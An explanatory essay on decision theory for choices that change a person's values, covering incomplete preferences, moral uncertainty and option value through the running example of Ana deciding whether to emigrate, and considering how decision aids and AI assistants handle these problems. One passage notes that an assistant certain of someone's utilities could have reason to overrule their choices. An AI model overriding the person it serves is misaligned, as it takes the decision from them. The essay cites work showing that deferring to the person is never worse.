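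Giving more weight to selves with similar values protects Ana's present outlook better. Pettigrew considers someone who can either try to reform an oppressive society or learn to accept it. Learning to accept it resembles the earlier problem of adaptive preferences, except that this person would adapt on purpose. Suppose the unreformed society is worth 10 to their past and present selves and 50 to their adapted future self, while a partly reformed society is worth 20 to all three. With equal weights, adapting scores (10 + 10 + 50)/3, or about 23, and beats reform. If the adapted self had only a fifth of the total weight because its values are so different, adapting would score 18 and reform would win.

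But a self with different values may have better ones. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can make a binding promise now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to his current ones favours making the promise. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, though her later values seem morally better.

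Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory allows adding a rule that gives better values more weight. But she thinks the theory gives limited guidance because so many considerations could affect the weights. This is a fair criticism. A decision aid can't calculate the right weights for Ana, but it can show her that the advice changes when her present view gets 7/11 of the weight, then prompt her to consider whether that view should count for nearly twice as much as her later one.

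### Whether past selves count

When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. After he lost the desire, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Most people would probably agree that Parfit's old desire gave him no reason to write poems.

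A deathbed case seems to support giving past values some weight. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religion, but at the end he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. It seems quite acceptable for her to call a priest, because her values have changed.

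Pettigrew has a different argument for giving weight to past selves' preferences, based on the sacrifices those selves made. Roshni's grandmother put her own interests aside to educate Roshni and hoped she would go to university, so it seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight after her grandmother's death. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and those years also helped her win a place to study physics, which she now prefers. Pettigrew thinks Blandine may reasonably give her old ambition some weight too, and that people who benefit from their past selves' sacrifices are sometimes obliged to do so.

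Unlike Roshni's grandmother, Blandine gave up her ambition. Pettigrew replies that the earlier Blandine never gave it up, because a later self with other values replaced her. This won't convince anyone who thinks of Blandine as one person who reconsidered. It is easier to accept that she is permitted to honour the old ambition than that she is required to.

Giving a past self even a small weight can change the advice. If present Ana has 70% of the weight and her later self 30%, moving scores 55 and staying 58.5. Ten years ago, Ana learned the language because she hoped to leave, and she would have scored moving at 80 and staying at 40. If that earlier self gets 10% of the weight and the other two weights shrink in proportion, moving scores 57.5 and staying 56.65.

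### Later approval and regret

In Krister Bykvist's example, which is the opposite of Deborah's case, someone deciding whether to marry knows that they will come to prefer whichever option they turn down. If a choice had to meet with the later self's approval, neither option would pass, whereas both of Deborah's would. Pettigrew's rule gives an answer in both cases because it doesn't use the later self's opinion of the option they turned down. Here, it compares how good marriage would be for the married self with how good single life would be for the single self, and gives some weight to the present self's view of each.

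Two menus show why this makes sense. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and is then served the sorbet. On the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both but hate chocolate slightly less, and is then served the chocolate. Although the diner will wish they had chocolate on the first menu and be glad they don't have lemon on the second, the first is plainly better because they will love what they eat instead of hating it.

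Similarly, Ana might move, value her life abroad at 90, and think that staying would have been worth 95. This wouldn't show that she had chosen badly, because if she had stayed, she would have become someone who valued staying at 55. Her later self would have a better complaint if she had given its values no weight, or had ignored evidence about what they would be. Painful regret matters, but it should already have lowered the value she puts on her life abroad, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

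### Planning for a change of mind

If Ana always gives extra weight to her present self, her preferences may reverse as a different self becomes the present one. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected that the kind of discounting Parfit defended can leave people open to exploitation. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with someone whose friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning they prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little to have it instead of a free ticket for *In the Heights*. By the afternoon their preference has reversed, so they pay again to switch to the ticket they could have had for free.

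He denies that this makes them irrational. If the friend hadn't offered the afternoon switch, taking *In the Heights* would have been worse by their morning preferences, and no fixed preference would serve them better in every situation. This is a reasonable defence of changing one's mind, but a person who can see the change coming may be able to plan for it.

Suppose Ana now rates moving at only 40 because she expects to stop sending money to her father once she has settled abroad. If she were sure she would keep supporting him, she would prefer moving to staying.

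| | Value to Ana now | Value to Ana later, if this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Move and keep supporting him | 70 | 78 |
| Stay | 60 | 55 |
| Move and stop supporting him | 40 | 90 |

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of problem in the 1950s, and Peter Hammond later illustrated it with a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop. Someone who chooses naively starts on the plan they like best and assumes they will follow it. Ana would move, intending to support her father, but would stop supporting him when her values changed, which is the outcome she now considers worst.

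Someone who makes a sophisticated choice predicts what they will do later, then picks the best plan they will actually carry out. Ana predicts that she would stop the payments, which makes moving worth 40 to her, so she stays. This avoids the worst outcome, but both selves do worse than if she had moved and kept up the payments. Staying is worth 60 now and 55 later, while moving with the payments would have been worth 70 and 78.

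Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, could give them that outcome. A resolute person adopts the plan that is best by their present preferences and keeps to it even when those preferences change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, objects that this seems to rule out ever acting on new values. Someone who made a plan for their whole life at twenty would still have to follow it at sixty. David Gauthier more modestly proposed adopting a plan only if it will look best at every stage, but none of Ana's plans would. She could tell her later self that she couldn't have moved without the payments. But by then she would already be abroad, and stopping the payments would raise the value of her life from 78 to 90.

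### Binding a later self

Ana could make the payments hard to stop by putting money for her father in a trust that she can't cancel before she leaves. Suppose the fees and lost flexibility reduce the value of this option to 67 for her present self and 75 for her later one. Both selves still prefer it to staying. Strotz called this strategy precommitment, and the traditional example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Pettigrew gives the everyday example of installing an app that cuts off social media after five minutes.

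With weight a for her present self, moving with the trust scores

67a + 75(1 − a) = 75 − 8a

At every possible weight, this is higher than the score for staying, and when a is above 5/14, about 36%, it is also higher than the score for moving without the trust. Once the trust is available, Ana no longer has to decide whether her present self deserves more than 64% of the weight, because staying can't be the best option. Her aid would probably help her more by looking for options like this one, which both selves prefer to staying, than by measuring the weights more precisely.

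The main objection to binding is that it takes an option away from the person who will want it. Pettigrew notes that many theorists of autonomy count this as a loss, but that whether it is one depends on whose autonomy matters. Ana is directing her own life if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each self, her present self is restricting a later self that can't restrict it in return. A later section discusses a similar question about the instructions people write for their medical treatment in case they can no longer decide.

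Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought she should refuse. As Pettigrew explains Parfit's reasoning, the older man differs so much from the younger one that he can't release her from a promise she made to his younger self. The case is persuasive partly because the young man's plan is admirable. If he had made her promise to keep the land from the peasants and had become a socialist later, fewer people would want her to hold him to it.

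It also matters why the later self wants to be free. The urge to stay on social media soon passes, and the person is then glad of the limit. Pettigrew observes that people side with the earlier self more readily in cases like this than when the change is profound and lasting. Sometimes the later self has learned something. If Ana's father no longer needed the money, or she had lost her job, even her present self would want the payments to stop. The trust could make exceptions for those events without letting her cancel merely because she would rather spend the money on herself. But she can't write exceptions for events she hasn't thought of, so she might give someone she trusts the power to release her if one occurs.

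## Options that cannot be ranked and values one is unsure of

Suppose Ana has considered both her present values and the ones she would have abroad, and still can't say which future is better. Her values may not rank the two options, or she may be unsure which values are right, for instance whether she owes it to her father to stay near him. To find out which it is, she could imagine learning the right values from an adviser who is never wrong. She would then know what to do if she had only been unsure of her values, but not if her values don't rank the options.

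### The small-improvement test

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent, which means judging them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and found neither option better. If the options had been equally good, a slight improvement to one should have settled the matter. But he could have learned that he would contribute a little more to the war than he had thought and still have had no preference. In that case, the options weren't equally good to begin with.

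What philosophers call the small-improvement test checks whether someone torn between two options is indifferent between them. The firm might add a month's pay to Ana's offer. If she was indifferent before, she should now want to move, but she may well feel just as torn. Her preferences would then be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

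Expected utility theory rules this out by assuming completeness. A person can choose an option without preferring it, so the common defence that people do choose in the end does not show that their preferences are complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several theorists, including the economist Robert Aumann, who denied that rationality requires completeness. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues against modelling people as having complete preferences and making occasional random slips, because their answers also change systematically with the way a question presents the options, as they did in the casino experiment.

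### Four explanations of hard choices

Villiger lists four explanations of why a choice can be hard in this way. The first is ignorance, meaning that one option is better or the two are equal, but the person doesn't know which. The small-improvement test can't rule this out, because if the gap between the options might be large, Ana still won't know which was better after a month's pay is added to one of them. Wang replies that the student's choice would have stayed hard even if he could have predicted exactly how each option would turn out. This rules out ignorance of the facts, but the student might still not have known how much each fact mattered. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers hold this view.

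The second explanation is vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "tall" does. It would then be neither true nor false that moving is better for Ana, though it would be true that moving is better, worse or equally good. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes incomplete preferences from indeterminate ones, using the example of a person comparing a career as a clarinettist with one in law. A person with incomplete preferences definitely has no preference between the careers, whereas for a person with indeterminate preferences there is no definite fact about which career they prefer.

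The third is incomparability, the view that some values have no common measure, so a life rich in one cannot be better than a life rich in the other.

The philosopher Ruth Chang defends a fourth explanation, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable and similar in value, but differ too much in kind for indifference to make sense. To show that such options are comparable, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad painter, so those two are comparable. Chang then imagines the painter improving in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. She thinks no tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

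A defender of vagueness can reply that the same reasoning proves that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Ana's aid doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it does need to determine whether ignorance is preventing a ranking. More research might reduce ignorance, but it wouldn't help rank options that are on a par or incomparable.

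### Utility functions that must all agree

A single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, because under it any two options either have equal utility or one has more. Theorists therefore commonly use a set of functions. The person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility on every function in the set.

Suppose Ana finds it equally reasonable to put somewhat more weight on her career or somewhat more on her family. Under both weightings, a move that goes well scores 100 and one that goes badly scores 10, so moving is still worth 55.

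| | Career-leaning function | Family-leaning function |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 55 | 55 |
| Move with a small bonus | 57 | 57 |
| Stay | 40 | 60 |

Moving scores higher on the first function and staying scores higher on the second, so she prefers neither. Adding the bonus doesn't change this, which is what the small-improvement test detects. A bonus worth more than 5 points would settle the choice, because moving would then score higher on both. She gave the analyst 50 for staying as a compromise between 40 and 60, which made the choice look settled.

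When a set of functions doesn't identify a single best option, the aid can still eliminate some options, and Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for this. The first removes an option only if a single alternative beats it on every function. The second keeps only options that come first on at least one function. Suppose Ana could transfer within her own country, which would be worth 45 on the career-leaning function and 56 on the family-leaning one. The first rule keeps the transfer, because moving beats it only on the career-leaning function and staying beats it only on the family-leaning one. The second rule removes it, because it isn't the best on either function. The second rule seems better here, because no mixture of these two functions would put the transfer first. But the first may suit someone who wants to avoid doing badly on either function.

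An aid that uses a set of functions can also recommend strange gambles. Suppose a fair coin toss would send Ana either to a post abroad, worth 100 on the career-leaning function and 20 on the other, or to a post near her father, worth 20 and 100. The toss is worth 60 on both functions, so she must prefer it to a third post worth 50 on both. Yet if she compares the posts directly, she prefers neither result of the toss to the third post. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that two plausible principles can't both hold if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. One is the standard independence axiom, under which mixing the same third prospect into two options, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. The other forbids preferring a gamble unless at least one of its possible results is preferable to some possible result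 of the alternative. An aid that uses sets of functions satisfies the first principle but not the second, and should probably warn Ana when its advice violates the second.

### The money pump

If incomplete preferences were irrational, a decision aid should help people get rid of them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, by arguing that people who violate an axiom can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. These arguments concern people who know in advance what choices they will face, so the loss isn't just bad luck.

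Suppose Ana has the offer with the bonus.

1. She may give it up and stay, since she doesn't prefer the offer to staying.
2. The firm then makes the offer again without the bonus. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer staying to the basic offer either.
3. She now has an offer worth 55 on both functions, although she could have kept one worth 57 on both.

Her preferences permit both trades but don't require either. This makes the argument weaker than the one against preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because someone with those circular preferences wants to make every trade. A defender of completeness has to say that it is bad enough for preferences to permit the loss.

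Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, and that the argument for completeness relies on one that is probably false. This is the assumption that what a person may rationally choose depends only on the options they still have, not on those they have turned down. Ana could instead adopt a policy of never accepting an option worse than one she has refused. She remembers giving up the bonus, so she would reject the basic offer and stay. She loses nothing by following this policy, and it doesn't require her to rank moving against staying in advance.

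Critics answer that this policy gradually completes her preferences. Once she has refused the bonus, she acts as if staying were at least as good as moving with it, so an observer might not be able to tell her from someone with complete preferences. That may be true of her behaviour after the first choice, but it doesn't show that she ranked the options before it.

Trading only for something she prefers would be a worse policy. If Ana held the basic offer and knew that declining it would bring a better one, she would miss the bonus, because she doesn't prefer staying to the basic offer. She needs to compare whole plans instead of single trades. The money pump seems to show that people with incomplete preferences should plan ahead and remember what they have refused. An aid that advises Ana with no record of earlier offers could lead her through this series of trades.

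### What forced questions do

Elicitation usually gives people no way to say that they can't rank two options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person with two utility functions will then look like someone who makes mistakes. In their model, a person who has to choose combines the functions with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If Ana gives the career-leaning function a weight w, then

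move − stay = 15w − 5(1 − w) = 20w − 5

and she chooses to move whenever w is above 0.25. If w averages 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will choose to move about 84% of the time. An aid that assumes a single utility function would conclude that she prefers moving and gets it wrong 16% of the time.

Her apparent mistakes don't look like ordinary carelessness, though, which would affect the easy questions too. She would never choose the offer without the bonus over the offer with it, because no weighting would make it the better choice. She is inconsistent only when the functions conflict, as participants in the kidney study tended to be when the patients' features conflicted.

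The misreading matters if an AI assistant can act for Ana. As an earlier section explained, an assistant that is certain of a person's utilities has a reason to overrule them if they make mistakes. Ana would give it that reason just by answering questions that had no right answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that leaving the decision to a rational person is never the worse choice if people can report that two options are incomparable and the assistant uses several utility functions. If the person does make mistakes, the assistant still needs to allow for uncertainty about their utilities.

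Forced answers seem to do more damage in some decisions than in others. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people choosing who should receive a scarce resource. Each person gave different weights to five features of the candidates. Those who were torn or indifferent settled the question in one of three ways, while the learning program assumed ordinary random error.

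| How the person settled it | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the difference in value between good and bad choices. An aid that makes thousands of small decisions could tolerate the average losses. Ana faces one large decision, so she has more reason to worry about the last column.

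Flanigan and Si also show that asking about one case at a time can miss values that concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone has two prizes to give and mainly wants each of two people to get one, but also slightly favours one of them, a relative. When asked about either prize alone, they can't use fairness to choose between the two people, because what is fair depends on who gets the other prize. Their answers therefore reveal only the favouritism, and a program that relies on those answers would give the relative both prizes. The paper proves that no number of such questions can recover how much a person cares about values of this kind. Someone who wants a life balanced between work and family may have a similar problem if a decision aid asks about jobs, homes and holidays separately.

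### Allowing people not to choose

The obvious remedy is to let people give another answer, such as "I can't choose". People often seem to need such an option. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews about kidney allocation and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in 18 of them. One participant said of a choice between two patients, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

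The extra answer is also informative. If Ana says she would choose a job near her father over one that pays 20% more, an aid can infer only that 20% isn't enough. If she says she can't choose, it can infer that 20% more pay roughly balances being near him. In simulations with moderate indecision, a program that used such answers had nearly recovered people's weights after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. A program that received only forced choices had an error of 0.16, even though those choices followed exactly the pattern it assumed. A program that discarded the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34. Having people specify whether they were torn or didn't care made almost no difference.

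These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but real people might say "I can't choose" to save themselves the effort. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment in which avoiding a choice put up to 10% of a participant's earnings at risk. The researchers still expected that participants might avoid choosing, either because they had no favourite among the options or because identifying one was too much work. A charge for not choosing would deter some laziness, but it would also push people who truly can't decide back into arbitrary answers.

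Some AI researchers fit models of people's choices that allow for incomparable options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley-Terry model so that people can also answer "equal" or "incomparable". The further apart the options' advantages are on different objectives, such as speed and safety, the more likely "incomparable" becomes. This makes the model harder to fit. The paper proves that with two or more objectives, no model that treats clear conflicts as incomparable has a convex fitting problem, which would guarantee that a search could find the best fit. *DPO Unchained* (2025) also proposes a model for AI training that lets people abstain when two answers are incomparable.

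### Asking, acting and handing over the choice

A decision aid that allows for gaps in a person's preferences needs a rule for when a gap matters. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple one. If one option is acceptable however the missing preference turns out, the assistant should act. If every possible preference can be met but no single option suits them all, it should ask. If no option meets the person's requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so it should suggest relaxing a requirement. For example, the assistant doesn't need to ask a group how it ranks two flats if a third is best either way.

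They tested language models on 4,320 tasks of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision about 93% of the time, and 303 of its 321 failures were on tasks where it should simply have acted. Part of the problem was how the tasks described the required answer. When that requirement was spelled out in a separate set of paired tasks, the model got both decisions right in 98% of pairs, up from 77%.

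In these tasks, the missing preference exists and the user could supply it. If moving and staying are on a par for Ana, she has no such preference, and asking again may only pressure her into inventing one. Villiger proposes that an aid should instead flag possible cases of parity and leave the choice to the person. The aid could look for cases where the options' values differ in kind, neither value dominates, and several explanations fit the person's data equally well.

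The last of these conditions also holds when an aid has too little information about someone, so a flag could discourage Ana from finding out something that would settle the matter. Wang suggests, but has not built, a more direct test that gives the AI several reward functions with different acceptable weights and treats a choice as hard when the functions rank the options differently. Someone would also have to decide which weights are acceptable, because too wide a range would make nearly every choice look hard and too narrow a range would make hardly any look hard.

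Once Ana knows that her existing reasons don't settle the choice, Chang thinks she can either drift, taking an option without really standing behind it, or commit to one and so give herself a new reason for it. In Villiger's example, someone torn between medicine and philosophy might resolve to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being, and so become a doctor. Ana might likewise commit to being someone who stays close to her family.

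It is puzzling how wanting a reason could create one. If Ana can give herself a reason for either option, committing may look like tossing a coin and then feeling strongly about the result. Chang answers that commitment can create reasons only when a person's other reasons do not settle the choice, so nobody can use it to make a bad option good. Even people who doubt that commitment creates reasons could accept that Ana may live better with a choice she is committed to.

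Villiger thinks a chatbot can help Ana commit, by prompting her to reflect or by offering a consideration that she recognises as a reason and adopts. If she just did what the chatbot told her, the commitment wouldn't be hers. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because a fluent argument for one option may feel like something she believed all along. An aid should therefore probably offer considerations on both sides. It should also ask her afterwards whether she committed, because her behaviour won't show it. In Villiger's example, someone who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis next time, just as someone who had always preferred it would.

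### Expected choiceworthiness

Now suppose Ana is unsure which values are right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose treating this much like uncertainty about facts. Each option gets a choiceworthiness score under each moral view, which measures how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that view were correct. The person multiplies each score by their confidence in the view, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

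Ana has 0.6 confidence in a view that emphasises making the most of her talents, on which moving scores 10. She has 0.4 confidence in a view that emphasises family duty, on which moving scores −30. Staying scores 0 on both. Then

moving = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6

staying = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

and she should stay. If she followed only the view she finds likelier, she would move. Expected choiceworthiness takes into account that moving would be a serious wrong on the family view but only a moderate good on the talent view. People reason this way about facts, as when someone refuses a treatment that will probably help a little but might do great harm.

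Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson reject the analogy. On their view, what Ana ought to do depends on which values are actually right, and her doubts about them don't change it. If she has no special duty to her father, suspecting that she has one gives her no moral reason to stay. This may be correct about what is right, but it doesn't help her adviser, who doesn't know which values are right either. A person can also be unsure whether expected choiceworthiness is the correct method, and it isn't obvious what method they should use to decide that.

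The method also makes sense only where there is a correct answer to be unsure about. Ana may believe there is one about what she owes her father, but not about how to weigh adventure against comfort. Pettigrew doubted that ordinary personal values are beliefs about one correct set of utilities. If Ana considers two weightings of career and family equally acceptable, multiplying them by 0.6 and 0.4 would wrongly treat her as unsure which is correct.

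### Comparing the scales of different views

The calculation assumed that a point means the same on both views. Suppose an adviser divides all the scores on the family view by three. The view itself hasn't changed, since it ranks every option and gamble as before, but

moving = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

and Ana should now move. Dividing by anything more than two would have reversed the advice. Villiger's anchor problem arose because Ana couldn't tell how large a point on Tomas's utility scale was compared with one on hers. Here, she can't tell how a point on one moral view compares with a point on another.

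Sometimes the views overlap enough to provide a common unit. If breaking a promise to a friend is equally bad on both views, Ana can measure everything else against that. The comparison is more doubtful when the views have little in common, because even an act that is wrong on both may be a minor fault on one and a grave wrong on the other.

Another solution is to rescale the views so that their scores have equal variance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose this for views whose scales can't otherwise be compared. Ana has only two options, moving and staying, so rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on both views. The more likely view then determines her choice, and she moves. Dividing the family view's scores by three no longer changes the result.

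But the result can now depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Ana could also take a dismal job at home, which scores −40 on the talent view and 0 on the family view. The talent view's scores are now much more spread out, so rescaling shrinks its gap between moving and staying, and staying now ranks highest. One remedy is to measure the spread over a wide range of possible options instead of the few on her list, but then someone has to choose that range.

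### Alternatives that need no common scale

Ana could avoid comparing scales by following the view she finds most likely, but the advice would then depend on how she counts views. Suppose her 0.6 is split equally between two views, one about developing her talents and one about independence. Each then has 0.3, so the family view becomes the most likely at 0.4 and the advice would be to stay, although her confidence in moving has not changed. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, since moving still has a 0.6 chance of being right.

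Both rules take no account of how much is at stake, so they can rule out a good compromise. Suppose a job in the capital scores 8 on the talent view and −2 on the family view. Moving abroad is still the best option on the likelier view and the most likely to be right. But the capital job scores only 2 points lower on that view and avoids nearly all the harm on the other. With the original scores, its expected choiceworthiness is 4, well above that of moving abroad or staying. Even someone who doubts that the scales are exactly comparable might accept this compromise.

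A third approach is to imagine a parliament, like the parliament of informed selves described earlier, where each moral view has representatives in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and they bargain over what to do. Some bargaining rules give the same result whatever units each view uses to measure value, and bargaining tends to favour compromises. But the outcome depends on what happens if the representatives don't agree. If Ana would stay by default, the family representatives can block any move they dislike. The talent representatives are in a stronger position if the default is instead to let a randomly chosen representative decide.

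Parliaments may also limit the influence of unlikely but extreme views, whereas expected choiceworthiness does not. Suppose Ana is 99% confident in the talent view, but gives 1% to a view on which leaving an elderly parent scores −1,000. Moving then totals 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so expected choiceworthiness implies that she should stay because of a view she almost entirely rejects. Someone who uses expected utility when unsure of the facts may accept this too, since people insure against unlikely disasters. But people can investigate how often houses burn down, and it is much less clear how Ana would check whether the score should be −100 instead of −1,000.

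She could also have both difficulties at once. The family view might imply that she must care for her father but not rank caring for him in person against earning more abroad to pay for better care. She would have no single score for moving under that view to multiply by her confidence in it.

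## Irreversible choices and the value of keeping options open

So far the aid has ranked Ana's options as if she had to choose today. If the firm would hold its offer for a year, she could also wait. Because she can't come home after moving, waiting would keep both options open, which makes moving today worth less than in the earlier calculations.

### Why a one-time calculation overrates a final choice

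Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, working separately that same year, found a bias in the usual way of weighing costs and benefits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that could become farmland. The usual method compares the expected benefits of clearing the forest with those of keeping it forever. This undervalues keeping it, because an owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year if research shows it is worth little, but an owner who clears it can't bring it back.

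Suppose waiting a year costs Ana 5 and reveals how the move would go, perhaps because the firm will have won or lost its main contract by then. On good news she moves and gets 100, and on bad news she stays and gets 50:

EU(wait) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 70

Moving now is worth 55 and staying for good is worth 50. An aid that lists only those two options would recommend moving, and Ana would lose 15 by following it.

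Before the cost of waiting, this isn't a quirk of her numbers. Someone who learns first can take the best option in each case, while someone who chooses first has to settle for the option with the best average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the first can't do worse:

E[max(move, stay)] ≥ max(E[move], E[stay])

For Ana the left side is 75 and the right side is 55.

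With a chance p of success, waiting is worth 45 + 50p. Waiting beats staying when p is above 10% and beats moving now when p is below 87.5%. Without the option to wait, Ana needed only a 44% chance of success to justify the move. Waiting is the best of the three options across the 30% to 70% range she gave earlier, so she doesn't need a more exact probability or a rule such as minimax regret.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should go ahead only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information. Ana's information is worth 20, because it gives her a one in two chance of avoiding a move that would leave her 40 worse off than staying. The size of the possible success doesn't matter here. If a successful move were worth 200, she would still move on good news and stay on bad news, and the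 information would still be worth 20. (A year's delay might cost her more, though, since she would be missing a year of a better life.)

### Quasi-option value and real options

Economists have two measures of what Ana gains by being able to wait, and their names are easy to confuse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out both. Quasi-option value, which comes from the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning given that she waits. If she waited and learned nothing, she would move anyway at the end of the year, for 55 − 5 = 50. So

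quasi-option value = 70 − 50 = 20

The other measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. They treated the chance to invest as a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price without any obligation to do so. Their option value is the gain from being able to decide later, compared with having to decide now or never:

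Dixit–Pindyck option value = 70 − 55 = 15

Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate's reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry value plus the value of postponing without learning anything. For Ana, postponing without learning is worth −5, because she loses 5 by waiting a year. If she lost nothing by waiting, both measures would be 20.

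Either measure leads to the right choice if the aid uses it properly. The 15 is a net gain, so any positive value means that Ana should wait. The 20 has to be compared with the 5 points by which moving beats staying today. (Traeger's full rule adds the value of being able to move later without new information, which is zero in Ana's case.) Adding the 20 to the 70 would count the information twice. Confusingly, the OECD uses "quasi-option value" for the net gain, which is 15 here.

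The practical importance of these values seems to vary a lot. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied price of giving up a year's learning was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants acted as the theory recommends, choosing less irreversible positions when they expected to learn more before their next choice.

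### When waiting doesn't pay

If Ana would learn nothing during the year, waiting is worth 50 and moving now is worth 55, so she should move. People who put off a decision because it frightens them may be in this position. Before recommending a delay, a decision aid should ask what the person expects to find out and whether it could change their choice.

The information also has to be good enough. Suppose that by the end of the year Ana will have a forecast that is right with probability q, whether the move would go well or badly. If she moves only when the forecast is favourable, then

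EU(wait) = 0.5 × (10 + 90q) + 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 25 + 45q

which beats 55 only when q is above two thirds. A friend's opinion of the firm probably isn't that reliable, though the result of a contract bid might be.

The firm could also withdraw the offer during the year, which would leave Ana with 50 − 5 = 45. If the probability of withdrawal is L, waiting is worth 70 − 25L, so she can accept a risk of up to 60%. The threshold is this high because a failed move would be so bad for her.

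Sometimes delay is the irreversible choice. If Ana already lived abroad and her father were dying, she would lose the chance to see him by waiting a year to decide whether to visit. The OECD points out that climate policy has irreversibility on both sides, since a country can't recover what it spends on cutting emissions but may not be able to undo the warming either. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) reports that economists have found opposing effects, which make it hard to say in general whether the prospect of better science favours cutting emissions more or less now. A decision aid that treats waiting as the safe default assumes an answer to the question of whether to act now or wait.

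### Trials and staged commitment

Ana could learn in a year at home whether the firm is sound, but not what living abroad is like. If Paul is right about transformative experiences, she could wait for decades without learning that. In such cases she has to act to learn, so the natural remedy is a trial.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can adopt an AI system now, run a limited pilot or wait. The pilot costs money and earns nothing, but it builds skills that make later adoption more profitable. In the model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost. The firm can also learn a great deal from full adoption, which is a reason to adopt at once. Tewari concludes that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the adviser can say whether what the firm learns from a small trial will be useful at full scale.

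Ana can't try the job itself without losing the right to return, but she might spend six months working in a third country from which she can come home. If this cost her 12 and gave her a forecast that was right 90% of the time, it would be worth

0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 90) + 0.5 × 50 − 12 = 58.5

A year of reading about emigration might cost only 5, but if it gave her a forecast that was right 60% of the time, it would be worth 52, which is no better than moving now. The trial is better than moving now, even though it costs more than the reading.

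Like Tewari's pilot, a trial can also be useful without forecasting anything. If Ana learned only how to settle in somewhere new during six months in another country, and this raised her chance of success to 70%, moving afterwards would be worth 73 − 12 = 61.

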